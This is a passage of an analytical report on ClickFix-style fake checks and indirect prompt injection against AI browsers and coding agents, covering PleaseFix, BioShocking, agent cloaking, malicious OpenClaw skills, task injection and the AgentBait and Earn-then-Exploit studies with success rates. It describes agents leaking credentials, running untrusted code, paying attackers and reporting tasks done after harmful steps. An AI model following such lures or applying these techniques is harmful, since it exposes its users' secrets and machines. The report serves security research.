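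The name PleaseFix mostly covers indirect prompt injection delivered through emails, invitations, links and other everyday content. The attack has no CAPTCHA and gives the agent nothing to fix. Zenity itself describes it as involving "No fake error. No user prompt." It therefore lacks the central element of ClickFix, a false problem that the target wants to solve. The two attacks are similar in that neither needs a software flaw, because someone with legitimate access carries out the harmful step.

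One group of PleaseFix attacks ends the way ClickFix does, with the attacker running commands on the victim's machine. An AI browser usually can't open a terminal, but programmers often run tools on their own computers that they control through a web page, and an AI browser can use these tools to act much like a desktop agent. Zenity got Comet to use such tools to give an attacker full control of the machine. Zenity did the same with Gemini in Chrome through a Jupyter notebook, a web page in which programmers write and run code.

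Perplexity responded to the calendar attack by blocking Comet's access to local files. Zenity says it bypassed the block twice, each time by writing the file's address in a slightly different form. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and its overview gives no success rates for any of these attacks.

### BioShocking

BioShocking resembles ClickFix more than PleaseFix does, because the page gives the agent a task that includes the harmful action as a step. The browser-security company LayerX named it after *BioShock*, a video game whose main character is brainwashed into obeying a phrase. Mascellino (2026) reported on it on 24 June 2026 in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

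The attack is a puzzle that the user asks their AI browser to solve. The first question is what two plus two makes, and the page accepts only five. After the agent learns that wrong answers win, the puzzle's instructions send it to another page to copy the contents of a text box. That address redirects the browser to a code repository belonging to the user's employer, where the user is already logged in. The agent copies login credentials from a file that LayerX had placed there for the test, enters them in the game and wins. Trail of Bits had used the same redirect trick on Comet with Gmail, but with a security check instead of a game.

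All six products that LayerX tested handed over the credentials: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. LayerX had reported the problem to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. It lists OpenAI's product as fixed, Anthropic's patch as failed, and its report to Perplexity as "Closed / ignored". The other three companies didn't respond.

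LayerX says the game convinces the agent that it has left the real world, so its safety rules no longer seem to matter. The test doesn't establish this, because LayerX reports no version in which two plus two makes four and the other steps stay the same. If the agents had copied the credentials in that version too, the false reality would have been unnecessary, and the simpler explanation would be that they were completing the task their user had given them. That explanation is plausible because Trail of Bits had obtained a similar result on Comet without a game. The test also favours the attacker by assuming a user who lets a browser with access to their employer's code play a puzzle on an unfamiliar site. A fake CAPTCHA doesn't depend on such a user, since people and agents expect to encounter CAPTCHAs while doing other tasks.

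## How lures reach agents, and what real attackers have done

Rehberger, Trail of Bits and LayerX all tested agents whose users had sent them straight to the malicious page. Criminals need another way to get an agent there. They already bring people to such pages on a large scale, and in 2025 Microsoft saw ClickFix campaigns target thousands of devices every day. Agents use the same search engines, inboxes and websites as people, so most of the same routes could lead them to a lure.

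### Routes to the page

When a user asks an agent to find a product or fix a programming error, the agent picks the search terms and the results to open, and the user may never learn which sites it visited. *Phishing for Agents* describes how researchers at Columbia University exploited this by planting posts on Reddit. Agents found the posts while searching for something the user wanted, and followed them to a malicious website. Once there, every agent tested gave away credit card details in ten out of ten trials. Those counts cover only what agents did after reaching the site, so they don't measure how often a search would lead an agent there.

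Email lets the attacker choose the victim, and an agent that handles someone's inbox will read whatever strangers send. Comet opened the phishing link in Guardio's fake bank message without checking the address.

An attacker who hijacks a website may not need to persuade anyone to visit it, because a user may ask an agent for that site by name. TechRadar's *New ClickFix campaign can deploy powerful multi-stage malware directly through Windows Terminal* reports that the attackers behind TerminalFix, the variant that sends victims to PowerShell, put fake Cloudflare CAPTCHAs on compromised sites. They targeted people, but an agent doing an ordinary task could reach the same page.

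Attackers can use ads to place a lure prominently in search results. TechRadar's *Experts warn this fake Claude install guide* describes a Google ad for a fake guide to installing Claude Code. The attackers used Claude's sharing feature to host the guide at a real claude.ai address, so a person or agent who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong with it.

Agents also read files that people rarely look at, such as llms.txt, which many companies publish to give AI models information about their website. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. They found 8,265 of these files, 120 of which pointed to code packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the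 names and published packages that would contact their server when run. The first contact, from a Fortune 500 company, came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The server's records showed that coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved in the installations.

Researchers ran this as a test, and it involved no fake check or error. But it shows that an attacker can sometimes reach an agent by taking over something a trusted page already recommends, without luring the agent to a new page.

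### How a server tells an agent from a person

An attacker who can reach both people and agents can choose which of them sees the lure. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists the clues a server can use to tell them apart. Many agents run on browser automation libraries, which often leave on a setting that reveals to websites that a program is in control. Some developers publish details that let websites recognise their agents. Cloud agents connect from data centres, which few home users do, and may fill in forms instantly or move the mouse unnaturally.

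The server can then send one page to people and another to agents. Dishonest websites have long used this technique, called cloaking, on search engines. An AI browser on the user's own computer is probably harder to detect than a cloud agent, since it shares the user's network address and hardware. But a page can also check for the browser extensions that some agents work through.

Criminals already sort their visitors this way, though in a campaign that Microsoft described in August 2026, they did it to hide the lure from automated visitors. They used more than 250 domains to install password-stealing programs on Macs. At first, the pages had the malicious command in their source code, where any scanner could find it. The attackers then put a small script in front of the lure that collects details of the visitor's browser, screen, time zone and graphics hardware and sends them to the server.

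Some of the script's checks look for automation. One detects whether the browser's developer console is open or a program is recording its output. Another looks for browsers that falsely report video support. If the visitor seems to be a person on a real Mac, the server sends a fake download page with a command to paste into Terminal. Other visitors get a blank page or a harmless decoy, such as a freight company's website.

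Microsoft doesn't report testing AI agents on these pages. A cloud agent running on a virtual Linux machine would probably get the decoy, which would protect it by accident. An AI browser on its user's own Mac has real Apple hardware and might well pass the test. The attackers seem mainly to be avoiding security scanners and have no obvious reason to turn away an agent that would run their command. They could also reverse the test and show a lure only to agents.

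### The parallel-poisoned web

Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, tried the reversed version in September 2025 and called it a "parallel-poisoned web". The experiment used a small internal website with documentation for an API, which lets one program use another. The server showed people the documentation, but when it recognised an agent, it sent a different page with a request to authenticate first.

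To do this, the agent had to supply a secret key from an environment variable, a named setting that programs on the user's computer can read. The page included the command for reading the variable. In Zychlinski's design, the agent then receives the real documentation and can finish its task, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

Zychlinski ran the test in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It succeeded with all three models.

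The test covered only one website, one fake request and one product. Zychlinski doesn't give the number of runs, so the result may rest on as few as three, one per model. In that case, a page that worked only half the time would still have had a one-in-eight chance of succeeding with all three. Zychlinski also doesn't say whether Cursor asked the user to approve the command. The server only had to recognise the agent in this one set-up, so the result doesn't show how reliably a website could identify the many agents people use.

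The attack resembles ClickFix more closely than PromptFix does. The page shows a made-up obstacle, gives a command that removes it, and lets the visitor continue. The command reads out a secret instead of installing a program, but the agent still runs it because the page presents it as a routine check. The page has no CAPTCHA, so a rule that agents must hand CAPTCHAs to the user would not have helped.

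Cloaking also hides the attack better than PromptFix's invisible text, which anyone can find by inspecting the page. A suspicious user who opened Zychlinski's site in an ordinary browser would see only the documentation.

### Genuine checks that a fake one could imitate

Agents had little reason to expect a check made for them when Guardio invented its "AI-friendly" CAPTCHA, but that is changing. In *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, Zhen and Hamilton (2025) describe Google's plans for checking agents. In their example, ten thousand agents try to buy a popular product when it goes on sale. Each might be buying one for a different customer, or they might all be working for a single reseller who wants the whole stock. A traditional security system can't tell these cases apart, and a shop that blocked all automated visitors would lose real customers.

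Google is therefore adding support for systems that let agents prove their identity, and controls that let websites challenge or block particular agents. It has also developed a check in which the user scans a QR code with their phone to prove that a person is present.

These checks could make fake ones more believable. People have become used to real verification boxes, and agents may come to expect them too. If many legitimate sites start checking AI visitors, an agent trained to distrust every page that claims to do so will fail at ordinary tasks. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents fall for fake checks more often once they are used to genuine ones, so this effect is a prediction. However, Trail of Bits found that Comet was more willing to follow instructions that seemed to be part of a security measure.

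How much harder it becomes to spot fake checks will depend on how the genuine ones work. With Web Bot Auth, one of the systems Google is adopting, the agent's software attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, so the model doesn't have to read or click anything. If most genuine checks work like this, a page with instructions for the model to press a button or run a command will still stand out. The QR code is easier to abuse because it gets people used to scanning a code when their agent is stuck, and a criminal can display a code too.

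Signatures also give a malicious server a dependable way to recognise agents. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their technical details to blend in with human visitors, which they can't do if they identify themselves to every site they visit.

### Campaigns that deceive people who use AI tools

No public report appears to document a criminal ClickFix campaign built for AI agents. Several reports mention both ClickFix and an AI product, but in most of them the attackers deceived a person.

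*Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes one such campaign, in which attackers passed off custom GPTs, which are personalised versions of ChatGPT, as legitimate products and used them to get people to run PowerShell commands. Similarly, the fake Claude Code guide led to MacSync, which steals data and gives the attacker remote access to the victim's Mac. Developers often install genuine tools by pasting a command from the maker's website, so the usual advice never to do this is hard for them to follow. In both cases, the AI product made the lure more convincing, but a person was supposed to run the command.

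Attackers can also use an agent after deceiving its owner. *ClickFix campaign targets crypto users with AI coding agent* (Patil and Robielos, 2026), published by Microsoft on 8 December 2026, describes a campaign that installed a malicious browser extension and abused a legitimate AI coding agent to steal data. The ClickFix lure targeted cryptocurrency users rather than the agent. A coding agent is useful to a thief because it can often already read files and run commands, and security software may treat both as normal. Training agents to recognise fake checks would not protect someone who has already let the attacker in.

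### Who ran the command in the OpenClaw attacks

The closest case to ClickFix against agents involves OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, which are mostly written instructions for the agent. Many come from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 criminals uploaded hundreds of malicious skills. Many claimed that the user had to install another program first, and the set-up steps led to a command that installed malware.

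Reports differ on who ran that command. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* describes instructions for users to copy and paste scrambled commands into a terminal, and one user recalled a prompt to run a single line of code. In this account, the attack was ordinary ClickFix that used an AI product as bait.

The security company Trend Micro examined 39 of the skills and found that the agent could also install the program itself. OpenClaw read the skill, opened the website it named and fetched the installation instructions. When it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the model recognised the trick and stopped. When it ran on GPT-4o, a much older model, OpenClaw either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install it.

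The attackers still needed a person for part of the theft. After the malware started, a fake dialog asked for the user's password, and another prompt asked for permission to control Finder, the Mac file manager. Trend Micro points out that OpenClaw users might already have granted that permission.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two more such skills, published on 17 May 2026 and aimed at people who trade on financial markets. Unit 42 is less clear about who had to act. It writes in one place that the skills wouldn't work until the user performed an action, and in another that the agent had to run the command. The steps on the instruction page included pressing two keys to search for Terminal and then opening it. OpenClaw can run commands without these steps, so the attackers probably wrote the page for people or copied it from an older scam.

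Either the person or the agent could therefore have run the command, depending on the model and how the user had set up OpenClaw. Trend Micro saw an agent run it, but neither company identifies a victim whose agent did, and we can't tell from the number of malicious skills how many infections happened that way. ClawHub was scanning skills automatically by the time Unit 42 investigated, but its checks had passed one of the two trading skills and reached no verdict on the other.

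It would be a stretch to call this a ClickFix campaign for agents, though an agent could fall for it. Most of the instructions suit a human reader, and the agent reads them only after the user installs the malicious skill. An AI browser can come across a fake verification check on the open web without the user installing a skill first.

### A fake error that costs three dollars to fix

Criminals have also put lures for agents on ordinary web pages. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation site for a Python library. The attackers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for the library would find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that a missing licence key had caused an error and that buying one for $3 would fix it. They repeated the offer in the page's metadata, which software reads but visitors normally don't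 see.

Like a ClickFix page, this lure presents a false problem and a routine-looking fix, and attackers clearly wrote part of it for agents. But it asks for a payment, so an agent that fell for it would lose a few dollars of its user's money rather than give attackers control of the computer. The site also showed the payment options to human visitors.

Zscaler tested the page on 26 models, using an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It's unclear whether any agent outside the test did. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks those payments may have come from earlier scams. The attackers also ran ten code repositories linked to similar websites.

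Zscaler found a second site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told AI models to recommend the site as the real one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also gave them the official one. In tests without the official site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake once. An assistant fooled this way would pass the deception on to a person.

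### Google's scan of the public web

Individual cases can't show how common these attacks are. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages each month. Google first looked for familiar phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or text addressed to any AI reading the page. Many pages containing such phrases are articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of the text, and people reviewed the results.

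Most of what remained was fairly harmless. Some website owners wanted AI systems to change their tone as a joke, or to add useful context to a summary. Others tried to get their business recommended over competitors. Many told AI systems not to crawl the site, and one directed them to a page that never finished loading.

Google found some malicious text, including instructions to send data to an outsider and commands to delete every file on the user's machine. It considered the deletion commands unlikely to work and thought most of the people behind the malicious text were experimenting or playing pranks. Google saw few of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

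The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so this could mean only a few more pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the scan with research by Forcepoint, another security company. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

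The scan is weak evidence about ClickFix in particular. A fake check can work on an agent without any of the phrases Google searched for, as Rehberger's did. The archive of saved pages also leaves out most social media and would miss a lure that a server shows only to agents. Chen and colleagues saw fake verification requests on live websites, which suggests that somebody is trying this disguise on AI systems, but a count of pages doesn't show who wrote them or whether any agent ran a command.

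## Why agents follow a lure presented as a step of their task

A user who asks an agent to read them the news is also implicitly asking it to close the cookie banner, dismiss the subscription offer and deal with anything else that covers the article. The user chooses the goal and leaves the steps to the agent. An attacker can therefore get the agent to take a harmful action by presenting it as one of those steps, because the agent treats the action as authorized by the user's request.

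A fake verification check works well as this kind of lure because real checks already interrupt ordinary tasks. The agent can't finish until it gets past the check, so complying looks like a step that makes progress and avoids failing the user.

### A task within the task

Security researchers call this method task injection. The attacker gives the agent an extra task that seems necessary for the one it is already doing. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 post by Jun Kokatsu on Google's Bug Hunters blog that has the term in its title. In the July 2025 slides *Operating Operator*, Kokatsu describes what seems to be the same technique under the name "Prompt Inception" and tries it on Operator, OpenAI's browser agent.

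Operator had at least three automatic safeguards at the time. One searched the screenshot for text intended to change the model's behaviour, another checked whether the current site was relevant to the conversation, and a third gave a warning on sensitive sites. Kokatsu looked for attacks that these safeguards weren't designed to catch. A small task that fits the user's request doesn't need to look hostile, and it can take place on a site the user already wanted to visit.

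In one demonstration, Kokatsu built a page that resembled a CAPTCHA, but the text to copy was the user's email address. Google offers websites a sign-in box that displays the visitor's name and email address. Browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading the box, but an agent can see everything on the screen. Kokatsu showed only the part with the email address, and OpenAI's agent, Operator, copied the address to solve the puzzle. OpenAI had trained Operator to hand CAPTCHAs to the user, and Kokatsu doesn't explain in the slides why it didn't do so here.

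Another demonstration used a fake error, like the early ClickFix pages. A link took Operator into a login process that stopped at a page with a secret code in its address. When Operator returned to the original page, it found an error message with instructions to report the problem by sharing the address of the page where the login had stopped.

Kokatsu also used a cookie dialog to distract Operator from the browser's full-screen notice. The browser displays this notice for five seconds when a website fills the whole screen, and Operator normally responded by leaving full-screen mode. But when a cookie dialog appeared at the same moment, Operator dealt with the dialog instead and kept working inside a fake browser window that the attacker had drawn on the page. Kokatsu links each demonstration to a video and an advisory in Google's security-research repository, but gives no success rates.

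Other researchers have developed similar methods. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes "task-aligned injection", which presents malicious commands as helpful guidance for the user's task. *The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method succeeded more than 80% of the time on five web agents. *AgentLAB* (2026) uses the term "task injection" for a slower attack that connects a harmful action to the user's task through plausible intermediate steps. In its example, the user wants to add an event to a calendar and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. The attacker first plants a reason to search the user's mailbox, after which sending an email seems natural.

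*AgentLAB* contrasts this with a blunt order to ignore all previous instructions, which agents typically reject because it has nothing to do with their task. Many defences also look for instructions that don't fit the task. Choi and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases against the best defences they tested. Their own attack keeps the user's task but falsifies the information the agent uses for it, for example by making a stranger's comment on a software project look like one from the project's maintainer. It succeeded in up to 50% of cases. That figure can't be applied to fake checks, because the attack exploits the way models read data formats rather than persuading the agent. But it shows how much a defence can miss if it only looks for instructions that compete with the user's.

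### Pop-ups that repeated the user's request

Experiments on models that are now old support the idea that a lure works better when it seems to belong to the task. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) placed pop-ups on the screen while agents carried out simple desktop and web tasks. Each pop-up had a headline, an instruction to click at a particular spot and a banner that looked like an "OK" button. By default, the headline was a short version of the user's request. For instance, if the user wanted to change the name on a browser profile, the headline was about updating the username.

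The agents clicked on the pop-ups 86% of the time on average. This figure counts steps, so an agent that clicked ten times during one task added ten successes. The clicks had no effect because the pop-ups didn't lead to a download or another site. The result therefore measures how easily the pop-ups drew a click, and is weak evidence of how often an attacker could have caused harm.

A real attacker usually won't know what the user asked for, so Zhang and colleagues tried two other headlines. One was an AI model's guess at the user's goal, based on what was on the screen, and the other was a fake virus alert. On the web tasks, an agent running GPT-4o clicked 62.1% of the time when the headline matched the user's request, 8.0% when it was the guess and 1.1% when it was the virus alert.

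The desktop tasks complicate this result. An agent running GPT-4-Turbo from screenshots alone clicked on the virus alert 90.0% of the time, almost as often as on a pop-up that repeated the user's request (93.3%). Zhang and colleagues observed that it tended to "resolve" the alert before turning to the user's task. A false obstacle may therefore not need to mention the user's task, as long as it looks like something the agent must clear before continuing. Most fake verification pages are of this kind, since a criminal writes the same page for all visitors.

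A simpler explanation for some of the clicks is that the screenshot agent may often have followed the clearest instruction on the screen without considering whether it would help the user. In 50 successful attacks on this agent, its written reasoning mentioned the spot to click in 88% of cases and the headline in only 2%. However, the agents that also received text descriptions of the screen mentioned the headline in 62% of cases, and written reasoning is an incomplete record of why a model acts.

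When the information the user wanted was already visible on the page, the agents tended to give the answer and leave the pop-up alone, which fits the obstacle explanation well. Telling them in advance to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. A more specific warning that also covered instructions to click reduced the attacks' success rate by about a quarter.

### Two tests for a lure

Wu, Hong and colleagues studied the question more systematically in *When Bots Take the Bait* (January 2026), which presents 500 web tasks, each with a lure built into the page. They call the attack AgentBait. The tasks covered shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email. Each lure combined one of five kinds of persuasion with one of four harmful actions: granting an unnecessary permission, downloading an untrusted file, giving away personal details, or giving away sensitive details such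 as a card number.

The researchers ran the tasks on five open-source frameworks, which are programs that let a model operate a browser. All five used GPT-4o, released in May 2024. An attack counted as successful if the agent's log showed it taking the harmful action, such as entering the card number it was given for the test. Attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and the rate varied little between frameworks, from 62.6% to 72.0%. The standing instructions for one framework, Agent-E, included a caution about login and CAPTCHA requests, but attacks on it still succeeded 70.6% of the time.

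Wu and colleagues classify each lure with two tests. The first, environment consistency, checks whether the page contradicts facts the agent already has. A notice that a PayPal account is frozen fails this test if the agent has information that the account is in good order. A notice about an unfamiliar shop's promotion passes, even if it is false, because the agent has no information that contradicts it.

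The second test, intention consistency, compares the harmful action with the user's goal and has three possible results. The action can conflict with the goal, as when an agent that should only be reading product reviews enters the user's home address. It can seem consistent with the goal but go too far, as when an agent registering for a website's membership enters a bank card number. Or it can match the goal, as when a job application requires an identity number. If the action matches the goal and the page doesn't contradict anything the agent knows, the researchers don't count the case as an attack, because the agent is doing what the user asked.

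This leaves five combinations, with the following average success rates:

| | Action conflicts with the goal | Action seems consistent with the goal | Action matches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page contradicts nothing the agent knows | 55.4% | 75.2% | Not an attack |
| Page contradicts something the agent knows | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |

When a page contradicted nothing the agent knew, lures succeeded 75.2% of the time if the action seemed consistent with the user's goal and 55.4% of the time if it conflicted with that goal. For example, an untrusted download conflicts with the goal of a user who wants travel tips and has ruled out downloads. If another user wants instructions for using a product, an untrusted package that supposedly contains them seems consistent with the goal.

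Contradicting a fact the agent knew made much less difference, only two or three points in either column. The highest rate in the table, 81.0%, came from pages that the agents had enough information to recognise as false. For example, an agent might know the correct web address of its user's bank and still answer a message from a misspelled one because the requested action fitted the task. Whether an action would advance the task seems to have influenced the agents far more than whether the page was truthful.

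The gap between the columns may partly reflect how the tasks were worded. In all four of the paper's main examples of a conflict, the user had ruled out the harmful action in advance, as with the travel tips. If the researchers wrote the rest of the tasks the same way, some agents may have refused because of the explicit ban and not because they noticed that the action was out of place. The agents would also have broken an explicit ban more than half the time, and a user who asks for travel tips without mentioning downloads would have less protection than the 55.4% suggests.

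### The same fake check on two errands

A fake check can fall into different categories depending on what the user wants. Suppose an agent reaches what looks like an ordinary security check that asks visitors to download and open a small verification program. The agent has never seen the site, so nothing it knows contradicts the page.

AgentBait's results suggest that an agent is more likely to refuse an action that conflicts with the user's goal, such as opening a program when the user asked for a summary of an article. If the user asked the agent to install a video player, the task already involves downloading and opening things, so opening one more program seems consistent with it, and the agent would be more likely to comply.

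The fake check also presents running the program as a requirement for seeing the article. An agent that believes this will treat that step as part of reading the article, so the action no longer seems to conflict with its goal. The agent is safer if it compares the action with the user's request, because it should then see that reading an article doesn't require running a program. If it relies on the page's description of what the request now requires, almost any action can seem consistent.

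The 55.4% and 75.2% figures are averages over many kinds of lure and harmful action, and the AgentBait tasks didn't involve opening a terminal, so the figures can't serve as predictions for either errand. Still, the comparison suggests that installation guides are a particularly dangerous place for a lure. For example, an agent that followed the fake guide to installing Claude Code would already expect to run a command.

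### Small changes to the wording

Wu and colleagues also tested how much a lure gains from sounding like the next step. They asked agents to register for a course, which they called course A, and put a malicious request at the end of the registration form. They introduced it in four ways:

- With an instruction to complete the following steps to finish registering for course A, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time.
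- With the same instruction for course B, which the user hadn't mentioned, it succeeded 48.4% of the time.
- With a note that the steps were optional and the agent could skip them, it succeeded 65.0% of the time.
- With no introduction at all, it succeeded 55.0% of the time.

Introducing the request with a sentence that matched the user's goal raised its success rate by about 23 points. The agents often repeated that sentence when they explained their actions, writing that they were doing something "to complete the registration for course A". Even without any introduction, the request worked more than half the time, simply because it was on the form. Nearly two thirds of the agents also completed steps that the page had described as optional.

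The experiment was small. Each framework's result is a multiple of one twelfth, so the researchers probably ran each version 12 times per framework, or 60 times in all. The attack would then have succeeded 47 times with the matching introduction and 33 times with none. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, so the matching introduction clearly helped the attacker. It's less certain that the introduction for the wrong course, course B, made the agents more careful. That version would have had 29 successes, and a difference of four from no introduction could easily be chance.

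Official-sounding words also made the lures more effective. When the researchers removed terms such as "official", "government" and "bank" from lures that imitated a trusted organisation, and left the rest of the page unchanged, success fell by 14.3% on average and by 30.8% on Agent-E. In one task, Agent-E had originally explained that it had to comply with government regulations. After the researchers removed the word "government", it wrote that it shouldn't disclose personal information. The word had evidently kept the agent from applying a rule it already had. A well-known security company's name on a fake check may have the same effect.

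Of the five kinds of persuasion compared, lures that posed as part of the existing process succeeded most often, at 76.0% on average, slightly more often than those that imitated a trusted party, at 75.8%. Promises of a reward succeeded 69.8% of the time, claims that many other people had complied 65.2%, and time pressure 62.6%. Some results differed widely from these averages. Time pressure was the most effective method against the framework Browser Use, at 83%, and the least effective against Skyvern-AI, at 43%.

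### Downloads, refusals and real websites

Of the four harmful actions in AgentBait, downloading an untrusted file is the closest to PromptFix. Agents did this in 69.9% of the tasks that called for it. They granted unnecessary permissions 80.9% of the time, gave away personal details 72.0% of the time, and gave away sensitive details 56.4% of the time.

The agents' refusals help explain the order. They refused most often when a page asked for something plainly sensitive, such as a card number, and much less often when it offered a download or asked for a permission. GPT-4o's safety training had apparently taught it that certain information is dangerous to give away, but this did little to stop it from clicking a button that looked like part of the task. ClickFix doesn't ask for sensitive information, so an agent trained this way may see little reason to refuse.

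Agents explicitly refused in 72.4% of the failed attacks. In the rest, they mostly ran out of time, clicked on things that didn't respond or picked the wrong part of the page. An agent that ran the same model but was better at using websites could have fallen for some of these lures.

The simple test pages might have made the attacks look easier than they would be in practice, so Wu and colleagues copied pages from 26 real websites and added pop-ups at the point where the agent would normally have finished its task. If the agent was looking for a recipe, for example, the pop-up appeared after it clicked the search button. The attacks' success rate was 12.4% lower on these copies than on the simple pages. Much of the drop came from agents getting lost or making technical errors. When the researchers excluded those failures and compared only successes with refusals, the attacks still succeeded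 more than 70% of the time.

This makes it unlikely that the results depend on artificial pages, but the test covered only the two most effective kinds of persuasion and the two most effective harmful actions from the original experiment, which left out malicious downloads. Every action also seemed consistent with the user's goal, so the test doesn't show how agents on realistic pages handle a request that conflicts with that goal.

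When a lure appears may also matter. In a smaller test, pop-ups present when the page loaded succeeded 54.4% of the time, compared with 36.0% for those that appeared after the agent had acted. Most of the difference comes from Skyvern-AI, whose rate fell from 72% to 8%. The other four frameworks averaged 50% for pop-ups at page load and 43% for later ones, and Agent-E was more vulnerable to the later ones. If early pop-ups do work better, that would favour fake verification checks, which normally come before anything else on the page. Malicious form fields worked about 8 percentage points better at the end of a form than at the beginning, perhaps because the agents took them for the last step.

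### Five pages of real help before the attack

An AgentBait lure has to convince the agent on first contact. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published tests of a more gradual attack they call Earn-then-Exploit. The attacker's website gives a coding agent correct advice, page after page, and makes a harmful request only at the end.

In one scenario, a company asks its agent to connect two business systems. The agent searches the web and finds a marketplace for software connectors owned by the attacker. Five pages take it through installing and configuring a connector, matching up the data, confirming the version and running a self-check. The agent can verify each step on its own machine, and each one works. By the end of the fifth page, the systems are connected and the test data has arrived.

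The job is already finished when the agent reaches the sixth page, a compatibility notice. According to the notice, the company must now switch to a different mode and load a set of rules from the marketplace. The agent downloads the rules, loads them and restarts the system, which lets the attacker run code where the company processes its orders. The agent then reports that everything is done.

Xu and colleagues built 56 such scenarios by combining eight kinds of office and technical work with seven kinds of harm. An attack counted only if it produced the intended change on the server, so it didn't matter what the agent reported. The agent could always complete the task without the harmful action. Three coding agents took the test:

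| Agent and model | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 48 of 56 | 85.7% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash | 38 of 56 | 67.9% |
| QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus | 34 of 56 | 60.7% |

The average was 71.4%, compared with averages of 19.6% to 32.1% for four existing prompt-injection methods that aimed at the same harmful actions without the five pages of help. None of the agents took the harmful action when the site contained no harmful request.

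The researchers tried each scenario up to twice and counted it as a success if either attempt worked, so the published rates are higher than they would be for a single attempt. If the two attempts at a scenario were independent and equally likely to succeed, the average success rate for one attempt could be as low as about 47%. The published figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly than to a company estimating the risk of a single visit.

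In the scenarios most like ClickFix, an attack counted as successful only if the agent ran untrusted code, and downloading it wasn't enough. The study's totals imply that these attacks succeeded in 16 of 24 cases across the three agents. Attempts to get the agent to send or publish something in the company's name succeeded most often, in all 24 cases. Attempts to get it to grant someone unauthorised access succeeded least often, in 13 of 24.

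Xu and colleagues' comments on individual agents don't match these totals. For example, they write that ZCode almost always resisted sending or publishing something in the company's name, but they counted a successful attack of that kind against ZCode in all eight scenarios. The overall counts are a safer guide than the comments.

### How much the help contributed

To test whether the help mattered, the researchers repeated the scenarios on two of the agents with zero, one, three or five pages of help before the harmful request. The attack on Codex succeeded in 25.0% of the scenarios with no help and 85.7% with five pages. On ZCode, the rate rose from 37.5% to 67.9%. The agents became more willing to follow the site after it had helped them, though this may not be trust in the human sense.

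Help was not the only reason the attack worked, at least on Codex. When the researchers put the same five pages before EIA, an older attack that adapts its instruction to the page, EIA's success rate on Codex rose only from 23.2% to 32.1%. On ZCode, help added about 30 percentage points to both attacks. So ZCode seems to have become generally more compliant, while Codex followed the harmful request mainly when it came after real help and was also well written.

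The researchers then kept the help and removed one persuasive element at a time from the attack:

| Version of the attack | Codex | ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.7% | 67.9% |
| Without references to rules or policies | 12.5% | 41.0% |
| Without the offer of a quicker route | 27.0% | 54.0% |
| Without the warning of what would fail | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| Without the deadline | 21.0% | 48.0% |
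| Without logos and official wording | 29.0% | 43.0% |

On Codex, removing any one element cut the attack's success rate to roughly its unaided level. Without the references to policies, the rate fell even lower. These references worked even though the agent couldn't check them, and official-sounding words also made agents more compliant in AgentBait. The sharp drops mean that the 85.7% result depends on a carefully balanced attack, and a criminal who got one part wrong might succeed much less often.

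The experiment doesn't show why the help works. The agent may have learned that this site gives good advice, or it may have fallen into a routine and treated the sixth page as one more step in a guide it was already following. The researchers don't report a version in which one site gave the help and a different one made the harmful request, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

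A fake check on an unfamiliar site isn't preceded by useful help, so the closest comparison in this study is the attack without any help, which worked in 25.0% of scenarios on Codex and 37.5% on ZCode. But if criminals hijack a documentation site that was useful to the agent earlier in the same task, the owners' content will already have provided that help.

### Whether the agent would find the site

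In the main experiment, the agents used a private search engine that covered the researchers' own pages. To test whether an agent would find such pages on the open web, Xu and colleagues put harmless versions of all 56 guides on public websites and let ZCode search with Bing. It found the right guide in 46 scenarios and used it in 43. In the other three, it rejected the guide because it was outside advice and the task concerned the company's internal systems. In the remaining ten scenarios, pages with similar titles ranked higher.

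This shows how often a search leads an agent to the attacker's page, which the Columbia University test with planted Reddit posts didn't measure. But the guides contained only genuine help, so the researchers' conclusion that the attack "remains effective on the public Web" goes beyond their evidence. The scenarios also used invented companies and products, so the guides probably faced less competition than a fake guide to popular software would.

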